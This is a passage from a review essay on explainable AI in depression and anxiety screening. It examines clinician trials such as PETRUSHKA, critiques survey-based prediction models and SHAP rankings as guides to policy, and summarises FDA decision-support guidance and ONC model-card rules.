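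Results from medical imaging are more encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that trust rose in 24 of 33 assessments and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34. However, some of the larger gains may have little to do with explanations. In one study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the explanations. In another study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations that showed similar examples.

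Expertise may also matter. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which AI advice with explanations misled lay people more easily than it misled experienced doctors. It concludes more generally that nearly every type of explanation can change how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

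### Later experiments with psychiatrists

Psychiatrists may also judge advice by its source. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023), 83 psychiatrists and residents saw summaries and treatment recommendations for a hypothetical patient with depression. Both groups saw the same text, but half of the participants believed it came from AI and half believed it came from another psychiatrist. The AI label lowered ratings of the summaries whether they were good or bad, but it lowered ratings of the recommendations only when they were correct. The experiment measured opinions, not treatment decisions, and did not test whether an explanation would have helped.

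Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, did record decisions. They asked 13 psychiatrists and nine primary care doctors to choose an antidepressant before and after using a prototype. It gave simulated probabilities of recovery and of three side effects for five drugs. One version showed only the probabilities. The other two combined them into a score for each drug:

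score = (w₁ × outcome₁ + w₂ × outcome₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

In one of these versions, senior psychiatrists had fixed the weights *w*. In the other, the doctor could change them with sliders, for example to give more importance to avoiding weight gain. Both showed how much each outcome contributed to the score.

Doctors rated the sliders as the most useful, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for fixed weights and 3.3 for probabilities alone. They also changed their choice most often with the sliders, in 33% of cases, compared with 16% with fixed weights and 26% with probabilities alone. But these percentages work out to only six, three and five changes, and nobody assessed whether the new choices were better. The doctors' own reports were unreliable. They said they had changed their choice in 33 of the 66 trials, but the software recorded only 14 changes in the 56 trials where the first choice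 was known. Even if they had changed their choice in all ten other trials, the total would be 24.

The sliders let doctors disagree with a system about what matters to a patient without rejecting its predictions. *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) draws a related conclusion from design work with clinicians. It recommends tools that patients and clinicians use together, with explanations available on demand when a prediction departs from standard care. Clinicians would then not have to read reasons for advice they already agree with, and could focus on cases where they or the model might be wrong.

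### PETRUSHKA: a trial with patients

PETRUSHKA is a web tool from the University of Oxford that helps patients and clinicians choose an antidepressant together. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how it predicts a patient's symptoms after eight weeks on any drug:

predicted score on the drug = predicted score on fluoxetine + expected difference between the drug and fluoxetine

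The first prediction comes from a model based on the English GP records of 187,757 people who took fluoxetine. The second comes from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants. Other models predict the chance that a patient will stop taking each drug and the risk of side effects. Symptoms, stopping and side effects each count for a third of the overall recommendation. Patients can say which side effects they most want to avoid, and the tool gives these more weight within the side-effect third.

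The screen then shows three drugs, with up to five dots for how strongly the tool recommends each one. Numbers and bars show the predicted chance of five side effects, and a drug's name appears only after someone selects it. Patients can therefore compare the predicted effects of each option, but Ostinelli and colleagues do not describe any display of attributions, which would show how much factors such as a patient's age or earlier treatment affected the ranking.

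In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2026, Cipriani and colleagues randomised 540 adults with major depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA tool or usual care. By week 8, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% in usual care, or about one fewer for every ten patients, according to HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*. In the PETRUSHKA group, 9% stopped because of side effects, compared with 16% in usual care.

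The evidence on symptoms is weaker. Patients' self-reported PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores did not differ significantly between the groups at week 8. At week 24 the average PHQ-9 score was 7.1 with PETRUSHKA and 9.2 with usual care, but only 129 people in each group reported a score, fewer than half of those randomised. The comparison would be misleading if people who were doing badly were more likely to drop out of one group than the other. Patients also knew whether the tool had helped to choose their drug, which could have influenced their answers. *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (Psychiatric News, 2026) notes that assessors who did not know a patient's group found no significant difference in symptoms at week 8 or week 24.

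The University of Oxford's announcement, *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026), mentions the improvement in patients' scores but not the blinded ratings. A safer conclusion is that the tool helped people stay on their medication, and that its effect on depression is uncertain.

The benefit also seemed to depend on who was prescribing. In primary care, 16% of PETRUSHKA patients stopped their drug, compared with 28% of usual-care patients (Psychiatric Times, *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics*, 2026). The difference among psychiatrists' patients was not significant. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists already know how to match drugs to patients. But subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves only 33 patients. Five of the 15 treated with the tool stopped their drug,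 as did three of the 18 treated without it. These numbers are too small to show whether psychiatrists would benefit from the tool.

### What the trial cannot separate

Patients in the PETRUSHKA group saw predictions, but they also discussed side effects with their clinician and received different drugs. Clinicians in the usual-care group prescribed sertraline to 52% of patients, while the most common drugs in the PETRUSHKA group were mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine. Some of the benefit could have come from these drugs suiting most people better. If so, simply changing prescribing guidelines might achieve that part of the benefit without a model.

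Cipriani told HCPLive that the trial could not show whether better matching or shared decision-making was responsible, and that finding out would take a different design, such as a factorial trial. Such a trial could compare four groups of patients, who would receive personalised predictions, a discussion of their preferences, both or neither. The psychiatrist Gratzer asks whether the main lesson is simply that giving patients more say improves results.

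The researchers rejected a double-blind trial because the comparison tool would have had to make random recommendations, which might have harmed patients. This problem would not arise in a trial of explanations, because both groups could receive the same recommendations from the same model while only one group saw the reasons. Any difference in decisions or outcomes beyond chance would then come from the explanations.

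### How far this applies to screening

Over-reliance does a different amount of harm in screening than in choosing an antidepressant, because an interview normally follows a positive screen. Trusting a false positive therefore does serious harm mainly if a convincing explanation leads the GP to skip that interview. In the practice of 1,000 patients described earlier, the PHQ-9 gave 85 true positives and 135 false ones. If GPs accepted a fifth of each group as diagnoses without an interview, they would be right about 17 patients and wrong about 27.

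When a model estimates that a patient's risk is low, the patient gets an interview only if the GP is worried enough to arrange one. An explanation that lists reassuring reasons could persuade the GP not to arrange it. Experiments on screening should therefore include patients whom the model wrongly rates as low-risk, and measure how often clinicians overrule the model with and without an explanation.

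An explanation could also influence the interview itself. If it lists insomnia and debt, the clinician may ask about both and learn something useful, or spend so long on them that the patient never mentions another problem. The antidepressant experiments cannot show which is more likely, because the clinicians read finished case descriptions instead of interviewing patients. *SimClinician* (2025) comes closer to screening by proposing a simulated setting for studying when psychologists accept, override or defer decisions on AI-supported diagnoses. Kelly's interviews with Danish psychologists about PrISM offer some insight into how clinicians might use explanations, but not into whether explanations improve their decisions.

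PETRUSHKA's results apply to screening even less directly. Everyone in the trial already had a diagnosis and had agreed to take an antidepressant, whereas screening can improve health only if the people it finds accept treatment and benefit from it. The trial suggests that a tool can change what happens to patients without showing any attributions, which supports the view of Ghassemi and colleagues that clinical testing should come before explainability.

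A direct test would randomise clinicians to see either a model's estimate alone or the estimate with an explanation, and compare their decisions with diagnostic interviews of all the patients, including those with low estimates. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct decisions from 75% to 80%, the test would need about 1,100 decisions in each group, and more if each clinician made many of them. Measuring the effect on patients' symptoms would take even longer, because only some of those screened have depression and only some of the decisions about them would change.

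## From survey models to public health policy

Health authorities use surveys of depression and anxiety to track how common symptoms are, to find groups at high risk and to choose which programmes to fund. Each use needs a different kind of explanation, and a model that suits one use can be misleading in another.

### What each use needs

A public health authority that tracks the prevalence of depression needs to know whether a rise in the figures means that more people are ill. To judge this, it needs to know who answered the survey, when they answered and how the researchers found them, but it can track depression well without knowing what causes it.

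To find high-risk groups, an authority needs accurate predictions. If people in rented housing have twice the usual rate of depression, outreach workers can start there whether or not renting causes depression. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) reports that public bodies increasingly use machine learning to allocate support this way. The paper measures success by the share of the worst-off people that a system finds. An explanation can help staff check whether a group ranks high because of a fault, such as an input that repeats the label.

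A public authority deciding what to fund needs evidence of a policy's likely effects. A model trained to predict who is depressed does not supply this evidence. Before subsidising rents to reduce depression, for example, the authority needs evidence that cheaper rents would have that effect.

### The Brazilian survey

Cavus and colleagues analysed PHQ-4 answers from 34,646 Brazilian adults, collected between March 2020 and June 2024. They recruited people through the Instagram and Facebook pages of a university public mental health laboratory. Some 84% of respondents were women, 51% were graduates and only 6% were over 60. Two-thirds scored 3 or more on the anxiety half of the questionnaire, and 57% did so on the depression half. Rates that high probably reflect who follows a mental health page, and the researchers accept that their sample does not represent Brazil. The survey therefore cannot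 show how common symptoms are, but it might show how they vary with age or time of day.

The researchers drew 100 random samples from the data, allowing repeats, and trained a random forest on each. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a slightly different selection of the data. The researchers calculated partial dependence profiles for age and hour of the day from each forest, with separate curves by sex, by education, and for weekdays and weekends. They then averaged the 100 profiles and drew a band around the average containing the middle 95% of the profiles.

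| | Anxiety | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | Peaks at about 1 to 3 a.m., then stays moderately high | Peaks at about 1 to 3 a.m., falls sharply by morning, rises again from the afternoon |
| Age | High until midlife, falls from about 50 | Highest in young adults, falls steadily, levels off after about 60 |
| Education | Highest in the least educated group, much lower in the most educated | Much lower in the most educated group |
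| Day | Slightly higher at weekends | Slightly higher at weekends |

One sex had higher estimates than the other at nearly every hour and most ages, although the written results do not identify which. The bands widened at older ages, where there were fewer respondents.

The height of the curves is less certain than their shape because the paper describes the outcome as a score greater than 3, whereas the usual cut-off is 3 or more. On each half of the questionnaire, about one respondent in ten scored exactly 3, so the two definitions give rates about ten percentage points apart.

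### What the bands measure

Cavus and colleagues call their 100 forests a Rashomon set and treat a pattern that appears in all of them as strong evidence of a real trend. But a Rashomon set requires a limit on error, and they set none. They say they kept every forest to avoid an arbitrary threshold, and they report no accuracy figures for any of them. Yet they also say the Rashomon approach differs from ordinary model averaging because it keeps only high-performing models, which requires some kind of threshold.

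A larger problem is that the forests are very similar, because they share an algorithm and inputs and their training data overlap heavily. A random sample of this kind contains about 63% of the original respondents, some of them more than once, so about 63% of the people in one sample also appear in any other. With more than 34,000 respondents, the share who screen positive would typically vary by only about a quarter of a percentage point between samples. Narrow bands are therefore expected and mainly reflect the size of the survey.

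This approach can miss models that are almost as accurate as the best one. In the earlier example of financial strain and loneliness, if researchers drew 100 samples from the records and kept the most accurate model each time, they would nearly always get model C, which uses both problems. The result would look stable, but they would not learn that a model using only one of the problems is almost as accurate.

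Elsewhere in the paper, Cavus and colleagues describe the bands more accurately, as a measure of sampling uncertainty and model instability. They also suggest that future studies vary the settings or the type of model. For a proper test, researchers might train logistic regressions, additive models and boosted trees as well as random forests, keep those within 0.01 AUC of the best, and compare their profiles. If the night-time peak appeared in all of them, it would be unlikely to be an artifact of random forests.

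Comparing models cannot correct a bias in who took part in the survey, because every model learns from the same respondents. Suppose a town has 500 graduates and 500 non-graduates, and 20% of each group are distressed. Half of the distressed people in each group follow a mental health page. Among people who are not distressed, 20% of graduates follow it out of interest, but only 5% of non-graduates do.

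| | Distressed followers | Other followers | Share distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| Non-graduates | 50 | 20 | 71% |

A survey of the page's followers would make education look strongly protective, although it makes no difference in the town. All 100 forests would show the same false effect, with narrow bands if the survey were large. Cavus and colleagues cite other research that found more symptoms among less educated people, so the pattern in Brazil is probably real, but their recruitment method could have exaggerated or reduced it.

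### Who answers at two in the morning

The survey by Cavus and colleagues drew responses throughout the day and night, about 15% of them between midnight and 6 a.m. They argue that this coverage makes their unrepresentative sample matter less for time of day, but it does not make the people who answer at 2 a.m. comparable with those who answer at 2 p.m.

Respondents chose when to fill in the questionnaire, and people who cannot sleep are more likely both to be on Instagram at 2 a.m. and to be anxious or depressed. The partial dependence profiles account for differences in age, sex and education, but not for insomnia, night shifts or unemployment, because the data used to train the forests did not include them. The PHQ-4 asks about the past two weeks, so a person's answers should not change much between lunch and midnight unless their mood at the time affects how they remember those weeks.

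A survey of Chinese students gives some support to the idea that sleepless people produce the peak. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Time patterns in online survey completion and offline psychological symptoms*, compared 680 students who answered between 11 p.m. and 10 a.m. with those who answered between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m. After adjustment for age, sex and other differences, the night and morning group had 44% higher odds of insomnia and 30% higher odds of anxiety. Their odds of depression were only 12% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect. Most students received the survey around midday, so those who answered at night had also put it off for longer, and the night and morning group includes people who answered after breakfast.

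Researchers need to follow the same people at different hours to separate a change in mood from a change in who is answering. *Will things feel better in the morning?* (Bu, Bone and Fancourt, 2025) came close to this with 49,218 adults in England, who answered about 18 times each over two years. Most of the variation in answering times (84%) came from the same people answering at different hours. PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores were generally lowest early in the morning and highest around midnight, but the difference was at most about 10% of a standard deviation. If PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, that would be at most about half a point on a scale from 0 to 27.

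Bu and colleagues excluded answers given between midnight and 6 a.m. because there were too few, so they can neither confirm nor rule out a peak at 2 a.m. Their results do show that Cavus and colleagues were wrong to call the effect of the hour previously unreported. They also cast doubt on the weekend pattern, because anxiety in England was lower on Sundays than on every other day except Friday, which showed no clear difference from Sunday.

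Other evidence also suggests that the hour is a weak indicator of an individual's mental health. In a British birth cohort, *Active night-time tweeting is associated with meaningfully lower mental wellbeing* found that the average hour at which people posted on Twitter explained 0.2% of the variation in depressive symptoms and 0.7% of the variation in anxiety. Symptoms probably do worsen slightly late in the evening. The sharper peak in Brazil more likely reflects who is awake, although only a better design could confirm this. Researchers could send invitations at randomly chosen hours and ask how people had slept, but sleepless people would still be the most likely to answer one that arrived at 2 a.m.

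### How timing can change measured prevalence

Whatever causes the night-time peak, it can distort comparisons between surveys. Suppose that 50% of people who answer at night screen positive, compared with 40% of those who answer by day. In the first year, 5% of responses arrive at night:

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 40% = 40.5%

The next year the researchers advertise late in the evening, and 25% of responses arrive at night:

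0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 40% = 42.5%

Measured prevalence has risen by two percentage points with no change in the population's health. In a region with a million adults, an authority that treated the increase as real would plan for 20,000 more people with symptoms. If each survey had 10,000 respondents, the rise would also be statistically significant, and larger surveys would make the false increase look more convincing.

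One correction is to weight both years to the same mix of hours. If the researchers weight night responses to 5% in each year, both surveys give 40.5%. This works if the advertisements attracted more people like the original night-time respondents, but it can introduce an error if the same people answered at a later hour.

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 50 originally answered at night, and 25 of those screened positive. If 200 daytime respondents now answer at night and 40% of them still screen positive, the night group has 105 positives among 250 people, or 42%. The overall rate correctly remains 40.5%. Weighting night responses back to 5% would lower it to 40.1%.

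An authority therefore needs to know why the hours changed before it corrects for them. Keeping the recruitment method and invitation time the same each year avoids much of the problem. Cavus and colleagues warn that timing may bias comparisons between years, regions and groups. This warning is their study's most useful practical point, and it holds even if their forests are not a true Rashomon set.

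### Why a strong predictor may be a poor target

An authority that moves from tracking symptoms to reducing them can go wrong by starting with the inputs at the top of a SHAP chart. Del Giudice (2024) describes the underlying mistake in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*. Researchers commit this fallacy when they use a model built for prediction to explain a phenomenon without considering what was sacrificed to make it predict well.

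Developers often bias a model's estimates on purpose, because this tends to improve predictions for new people. The lasso is one method that does this. If debt and unemployment carry much the same information, the lasso may keep only one of them, and the one it removes may matter just as much to people's health.

An input can also rank high because researchers measured it well. Suppose that debt and loneliness are unrelated to each other and that each accounts for 16% of the variation in distress. The survey takes debt from bank records, and 90% of the variation in that measure is real. It measures loneliness with one vague question, and only half of the variation in the answers is real. The share of distress that each measure can explain is then:

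- debt: 0.16 × 0.9 = 14.4%
- loneliness: 0.16 × 0.5 = 8%

Debt looks nearly twice as important, and an authority might fund debt advice instead of social groups because of the quality of a questionnaire.

Del Giudice accepts that learning about a phenomenon from a predictive model can be justified when there is good reason to believe that the model's assumptions match the phenomenon. A conclusion reached by faulty reasoning may also still be true. He also warns against concluding that a phenomenon is inconsistent because models rank its predictors differently. If social support ranks first in one country and delayed medical care in another, this alone does not show that depression has different causes in the two places.

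Even an accurate association does not show which factor causes the other, since depression can lead to job loss as well as result from it. Poverty can also make people depressed and cause them to seek medical care late, in which case faster appointments might do little for their mood. Public authorities also cannot change some causes, such as bereavement.

### From a ranking to a recommendation

In *Machine learning for anxiety and depression profiling and risk assessment*, Villanueva Benito, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) used survey data from 9,291 adults in Catalonia, collected after the first outbreak of COVID-19. They grouped people as healthy, mild or severe by their scores on the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, another screening instrument. Poor social support had the highest average SHAP value for both anxiety and depression, followed by poor self-rated health. Having a chronic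 mental health condition also ranked high.

The researchers hope that their tool will help set priorities for public health policy. They suggest programmes to increase sleep among women with high stress and to improve social support among people with existing health problems. These suggestions assume that SHAP values reflect causes, although the researchers state that this is not necessarily so. The survey recorded symptoms and many of the circumstances at the same time, so it cannot show whether isolation led to depression or the reverse. Both programmes may be worthwhile, but the evidence for them has to come from other research.

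The SHAP ranking also describes only one of several models that performed about equally well. For depression, XGBoost had an average AUC of 0.780 across pairs of severity groups, compared with 0.775 for a neural network, 0.774 for a random forest and 0.771 for logistic regression. These gaps are smaller than the variation in XGBoost's results between test groups. Comparing explanations from all four models would show whether social support ranks first in each.

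The Catalan model is better suited to finding people at risk, but its accuracy limits how an authority should use the results. It detected 60% of people with severe depression, and 26% of those it flagged as severe had severe depression. It would therefore flag about 1,260 participants to find about 330 of the 547 severe cases. That may be accurate enough for deciding who receives a letter offering an assessment, but not for assigning expensive treatment.

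For the simpler task of separating healthy people from everyone else, Villanueva Benito and colleagues report that 72% of the people flagged for depression were truly at risk. This figure is consistent with the accuracy and sensitivity in the same table only if about half of the participants were at risk, but the actual share was 27%. At that rate, roughly half of the people flagged would be at risk. An authority that relied on the published 72% would therefore expect too few false positives.

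The researchers also grouped people with severe symptoms by their SHAP values, so that each group could receive a programme suited to its main risk factors. One of the nine depression groups had no characteristic risk factor and contained many people the model had failed to identify. An authority that designed programmes only for groups with clear risk profiles would leave these people out.

### When the explanation does not match the data

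Bouktif, Khanday and Ouni (2026), in *Revealing the impact of COVID-19 on mental health through machine learning*, make stronger claims based on the US National Health Interview Survey. They used more than 100,000 entries from 2019 to 2022 to predict whether a person's depression was low, moderate or severe. They call delayed medical care, family poverty, job loss and reduced social activity "critical drivers" of worse mental health, and say that planning for future pandemics should consider such factors.

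The paper's depression labels are doubtful, even apart from the question of cause. In its table, 57% of the 2019 entries are labeled as severe depression, which is implausible for a survey of the general adult population. That share fell every year, to 53% in 2022, although the researchers write that depression increased significantly during the pandemic. They may have miscoded the labels, or the labels may measure something other than depression.

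The paper's most accurate model was a random forest, which had an accuracy of about 98%. But the chart of influential factors came from a different kind of model, an Explainable Boosting Classifier. The forest's inputs were 200 mathematical combinations of the survey answers, so a factor such as delayed care was not a separate input. The forest's accuracy is therefore not evidence for the chart's ranking of factors. Job loss appears in the conclusions but not among the five factors the paper discusses in detail.

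Bouktif and colleagues also treat a fall in accuracy as evidence that the pandemic changed mental health. A forest trained on 2019 data correctly classified 87.5% of entries from 2020. The paper gives its accuracy within 2019 as 98% in one place and 87% in another. If the lower figure is correct, the model did no worse on the 2020 data. Even a real fall could have other causes, since the number of items in the dataset rose from 533 to 616 between the two years.

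A British study has the advantage of measuring its inputs before anyone was diagnosed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Depression in Women With Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Fatty Liver Disease*, followed 39,430 women in the UK Biobank, a large health research project. None had a recorded history of depression at the start, and 611 were diagnosed within five years. The most influential inputs by SHAP were red blood cell count, neighborhood deprivation, and the count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell.

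The researchers write that their SHAP results identify "modifiable clinical risk factors" that could guide interventions. Doctors can change some blood counts, but doing so would not necessarily prevent depression. A low red cell count may be a sign of a long illness that also affects mood. The order of events is also less certain than it seems, because the study included women already taking antidepressants, some of whom may have had depression that the records missed.

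Low neutrophil counts raised the estimated risk in the SHAP analysis, but high counts raised it in a separate analysis of one input at a time. Neutrophils make up much of the total white cell count, which was also an input, so the model may have divided one signal between two overlapping measures. A clinician could not tell from these results whether to raise or lower the count.

Physical activity is a more plausible target for a public programme, but it has a similar problem. Low activity raised risk in the SHAP analysis, but in the other analysis risk peaked at a moderate level of around 3,000 units a week. The study's abstract nevertheless describes moderate activity as protective.

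The model's AUC of 0.96 should not reassure a health authority on these points. Li and colleagues report a sensitivity of 88.6%, a specificity of 94.2% and an accuracy of 91.4%. The accuracy is exactly halfway between the other two figures, which implies that half of the women in the test data developed depression, compared with 1.55% of the full cohort. With the same sensitivity and specificity in the full cohort, the model would flag about 2,790 women, of whom 540 (19%) would develop depression. Adding up its predicted probabilities would also forecast far too many cases.

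### Choosing whom to help

People at the highest risk are not always those whom a programme would help most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes two rules for deciding who gets a service:

- by risk: offer it if the probability of a bad outcome is above a threshold;
- by benefit: offer it if the programme would improve the person's expected outcome by more than a threshold.

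A hypothetical support programme has 1,000 places. In one group, 40% of people would become depressed without it and 38% with it. In another group, the figures are 20% and 12%. Giving every place to the first group prevents 20 cases, while giving them to the second prevents 80. A risk model would rank the first group higher, and the explanation for that ranking could be completely accurate even though the programme would prevent fewer cases there. An authority may still decide to favour the people in greatest need, but it should know how many more cases it could have prevented.

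Existing services also complicate the ranking. If a counselling scheme has cut a town's rate of depression from 20% to 10%, a model trained on current data will rate the town as low-risk. If the authority then moves the money elsewhere, the old rate could return. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes models that avoid this mistake by predicting what would happen under a hypothetical decision, such as closing the scheme. These models need causal assumptions as well as data, and some of those assumptions cannot be tested.

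### Evidence for a funding decision

A randomised trial gives the most direct estimate of what a programme does. An authority could assign people or whole districts to a sleep programme by lottery and later compare their symptoms with those of people who were not assigned to it. Because better sleep lowers a PHQ-9 total even if nobody's mood changes, the researchers should also report separate results for the items that do not concern sleep or tiredness.

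Authorities cannot always run a trial, but they can sometimes learn from a change that affected one place and not another. Suppose one region raises housing benefit and its rate of depression falls from 14% to 11%. In a similar region without the increase, the rate falls from 13% to 12%. The estimated effect of the increase is the difference between the two falls:

(14 − 11) − (13 − 12) = 2 percentage points

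This natural experiment is convincing only if the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend. Several years of earlier data can make this assumption more plausible but cannot prove it.

Where neither is available, researchers can build a causal model, which begins with stated assumptions about what affects what. To estimate the effect of job loss on depression, they would adjust for earlier depression, since it can lead to both job loss and later depression. They would not adjust for loneliness that began after the job loss, because job loss may cause depression partly through loneliness. A predictive model, by contrast, uses any input that improves its predictions.

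An authority also needs to know what each programme costs. The invented figures below show how a SHAP ranking can lead it to choose the less effective programme.

| | Sleep programme | Debt advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value of the problem | 6 points | 3 points |
| Cost per person | £150 | £300 |
| Fall in depression in a trial | 1 point | 5 points |
| People reached with £1 million | 6,667 | 3,333 |
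| Cases prevented with £1 million | 67 | 167 |

Poor sleep is the stronger predictor and the sleep programme costs half as much per person, but debt advice prevents more than twice as many cases for the same money. SHAP values should be used earlier, to help decide which problems deserve a trial, and are not part of this calculation.

Public services already ration support by predicted risk, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls the use of risk thresholds pervasive. The Catalan, American and British studies make recommendations but do not evaluate decisions made by an authority. Villanueva Benito and colleagues say their model needs more varied training data and tests in other populations before clinics use it. An authority that wants to act sooner could introduce a programme in stages, choose at random which districts start first, and compare them with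 the districts still waiting.

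## What the law requires to be explained

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom gives every screened patient a right to know why a model rated their risk as high or low. Under US device law, one test is whether a clinician can check the software's recommendation. EU law requires developers to give clinics information about the systems they use, and gives patients a right to an explanation only for certain decisions. A health authority that uses a survey model to plan services has almost no legal duty to explain it to anyone.

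### How software escapes device regulation in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

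1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

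The fourth condition comes closest to a duty to explain. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the software's purpose and intended users, listing its inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it, on what data and with what results. The software should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data. The model does not have to be interpretable, and it can be proprietary.

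Two of the agency's examples show how software can fail. In the first, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. Its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs or show that the training and test data were independent, and the clinician cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". In the second, a program ranks treatments for depression by their results in clinical studies. It fails because the clinician cannot read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

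Going by the first example, a screening model would probably need to show something like a list of attributions. A SHAP chart might be enough, but the FDA sets no test of whether such a chart is faithful to the model. It says developers may need usability testing, which can show that clinicians understand an explanation but not that the explanation is correct.

The exemption also assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for advice will use their own judgement. The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues casts doubt on this because explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. Software that meets the four conditions still needs no FDA review before sale, so the law lets explanation replace outside testing, which is the opposite of what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

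### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The main change concerns the third condition. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software could previously offer only a list of treatment recommendations. The 2022 guidance also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function, which was a serious obstacle for screening models.

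The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that predicts future heart disease and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse this policy without a new law.

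The revision also moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Screening at a routine appointment is not urgent, but an alarm for imminent suicide risk probably is, because the FDA counts alarms for stroke and sepsis as devices. Covington points out that the agency has not explained how to distinguish urgent decisions from non-urgent ones.

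### Three screening products under the US test

The table applies the four conditions to three hypothetical products.

| Condition | Questionnaire model for clinicians | Voice screener for clinicians | Questionnaire app for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image or signal | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |
| Uses medical information | Meets it if the inputs are clinically relevant | Fails | Meets it |
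| Recommends to a professional | Meets it if it suggests next steps | Fails if it gives a diagnosis | Fails |
| Basis open to review | Depends on what the developer discloses | Cannot rescue it | Fails |
| Likely status | Not a device | Device | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules |

The wording of the questionnaire model's output affects whether it meets the third condition. "Consider a diagnostic interview" is a next step for the clinician to weigh, while "this patient has major depression" is a specific diagnosis and fails the condition. "This patient has a 20% risk" falls between the two. It resembles the heart disease example, but that model predicts future events, and the FDA gives no example of a model that estimates the chance of a current mental disorder.

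The FDA also requires that well-understood and accepted sources support each input's relevance to patient care. PHQ-9 answers easily meet this requirement, but having up-to-date vaccinations, the top SHAP predictor for anxiety in the student model from Nice, might not.

The guidance classes software as a device if it analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis. The voice screener works in a similar way, and no explanation would exempt it. Software that uses data from wearable sensors may or may not be a device. The FDA accepts a program that uses a lung patient's average number of steps per day, but treats repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern. A depression model that looks for daily rhythms in wrist movement would therefore probably be a device, while one that used only average steps might not.

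Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers is legally a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. Under a separate policy on mobile apps, however, the FDA leaves many low-risk products unregulated, including symptom checklists that advise people when to see a doctor. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm AGG, explains that developers can also present an app as a wellness product if they avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. None of these routes entitles the user to the reasons for a result. A patient using an app alone may therefore receive less explanation than a clinician using the same questionnaire, although the patient is less able to spot a mistake.

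### Model cards and their removal

A second set of US rules covers software in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified systems that supply a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it, as Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. These "model cards" cover who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, training data, known risks and accuracy, and plans for monitoring it. The duty applies only to tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so a hospital that builds its own screening model does not have to provide a model card.

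A model card describes the tool in general and does not explain any one patient's result. A GP could learn from it that developers trained a depression model on students, but not why the model flagged a particular retired patient.

In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC at first urged clinicians to ask their managers and developers to "show me the source attributes!" In December 2025, it proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the model cards and remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but does abolish the model cards and the related risk-management duties. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human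 Services*.

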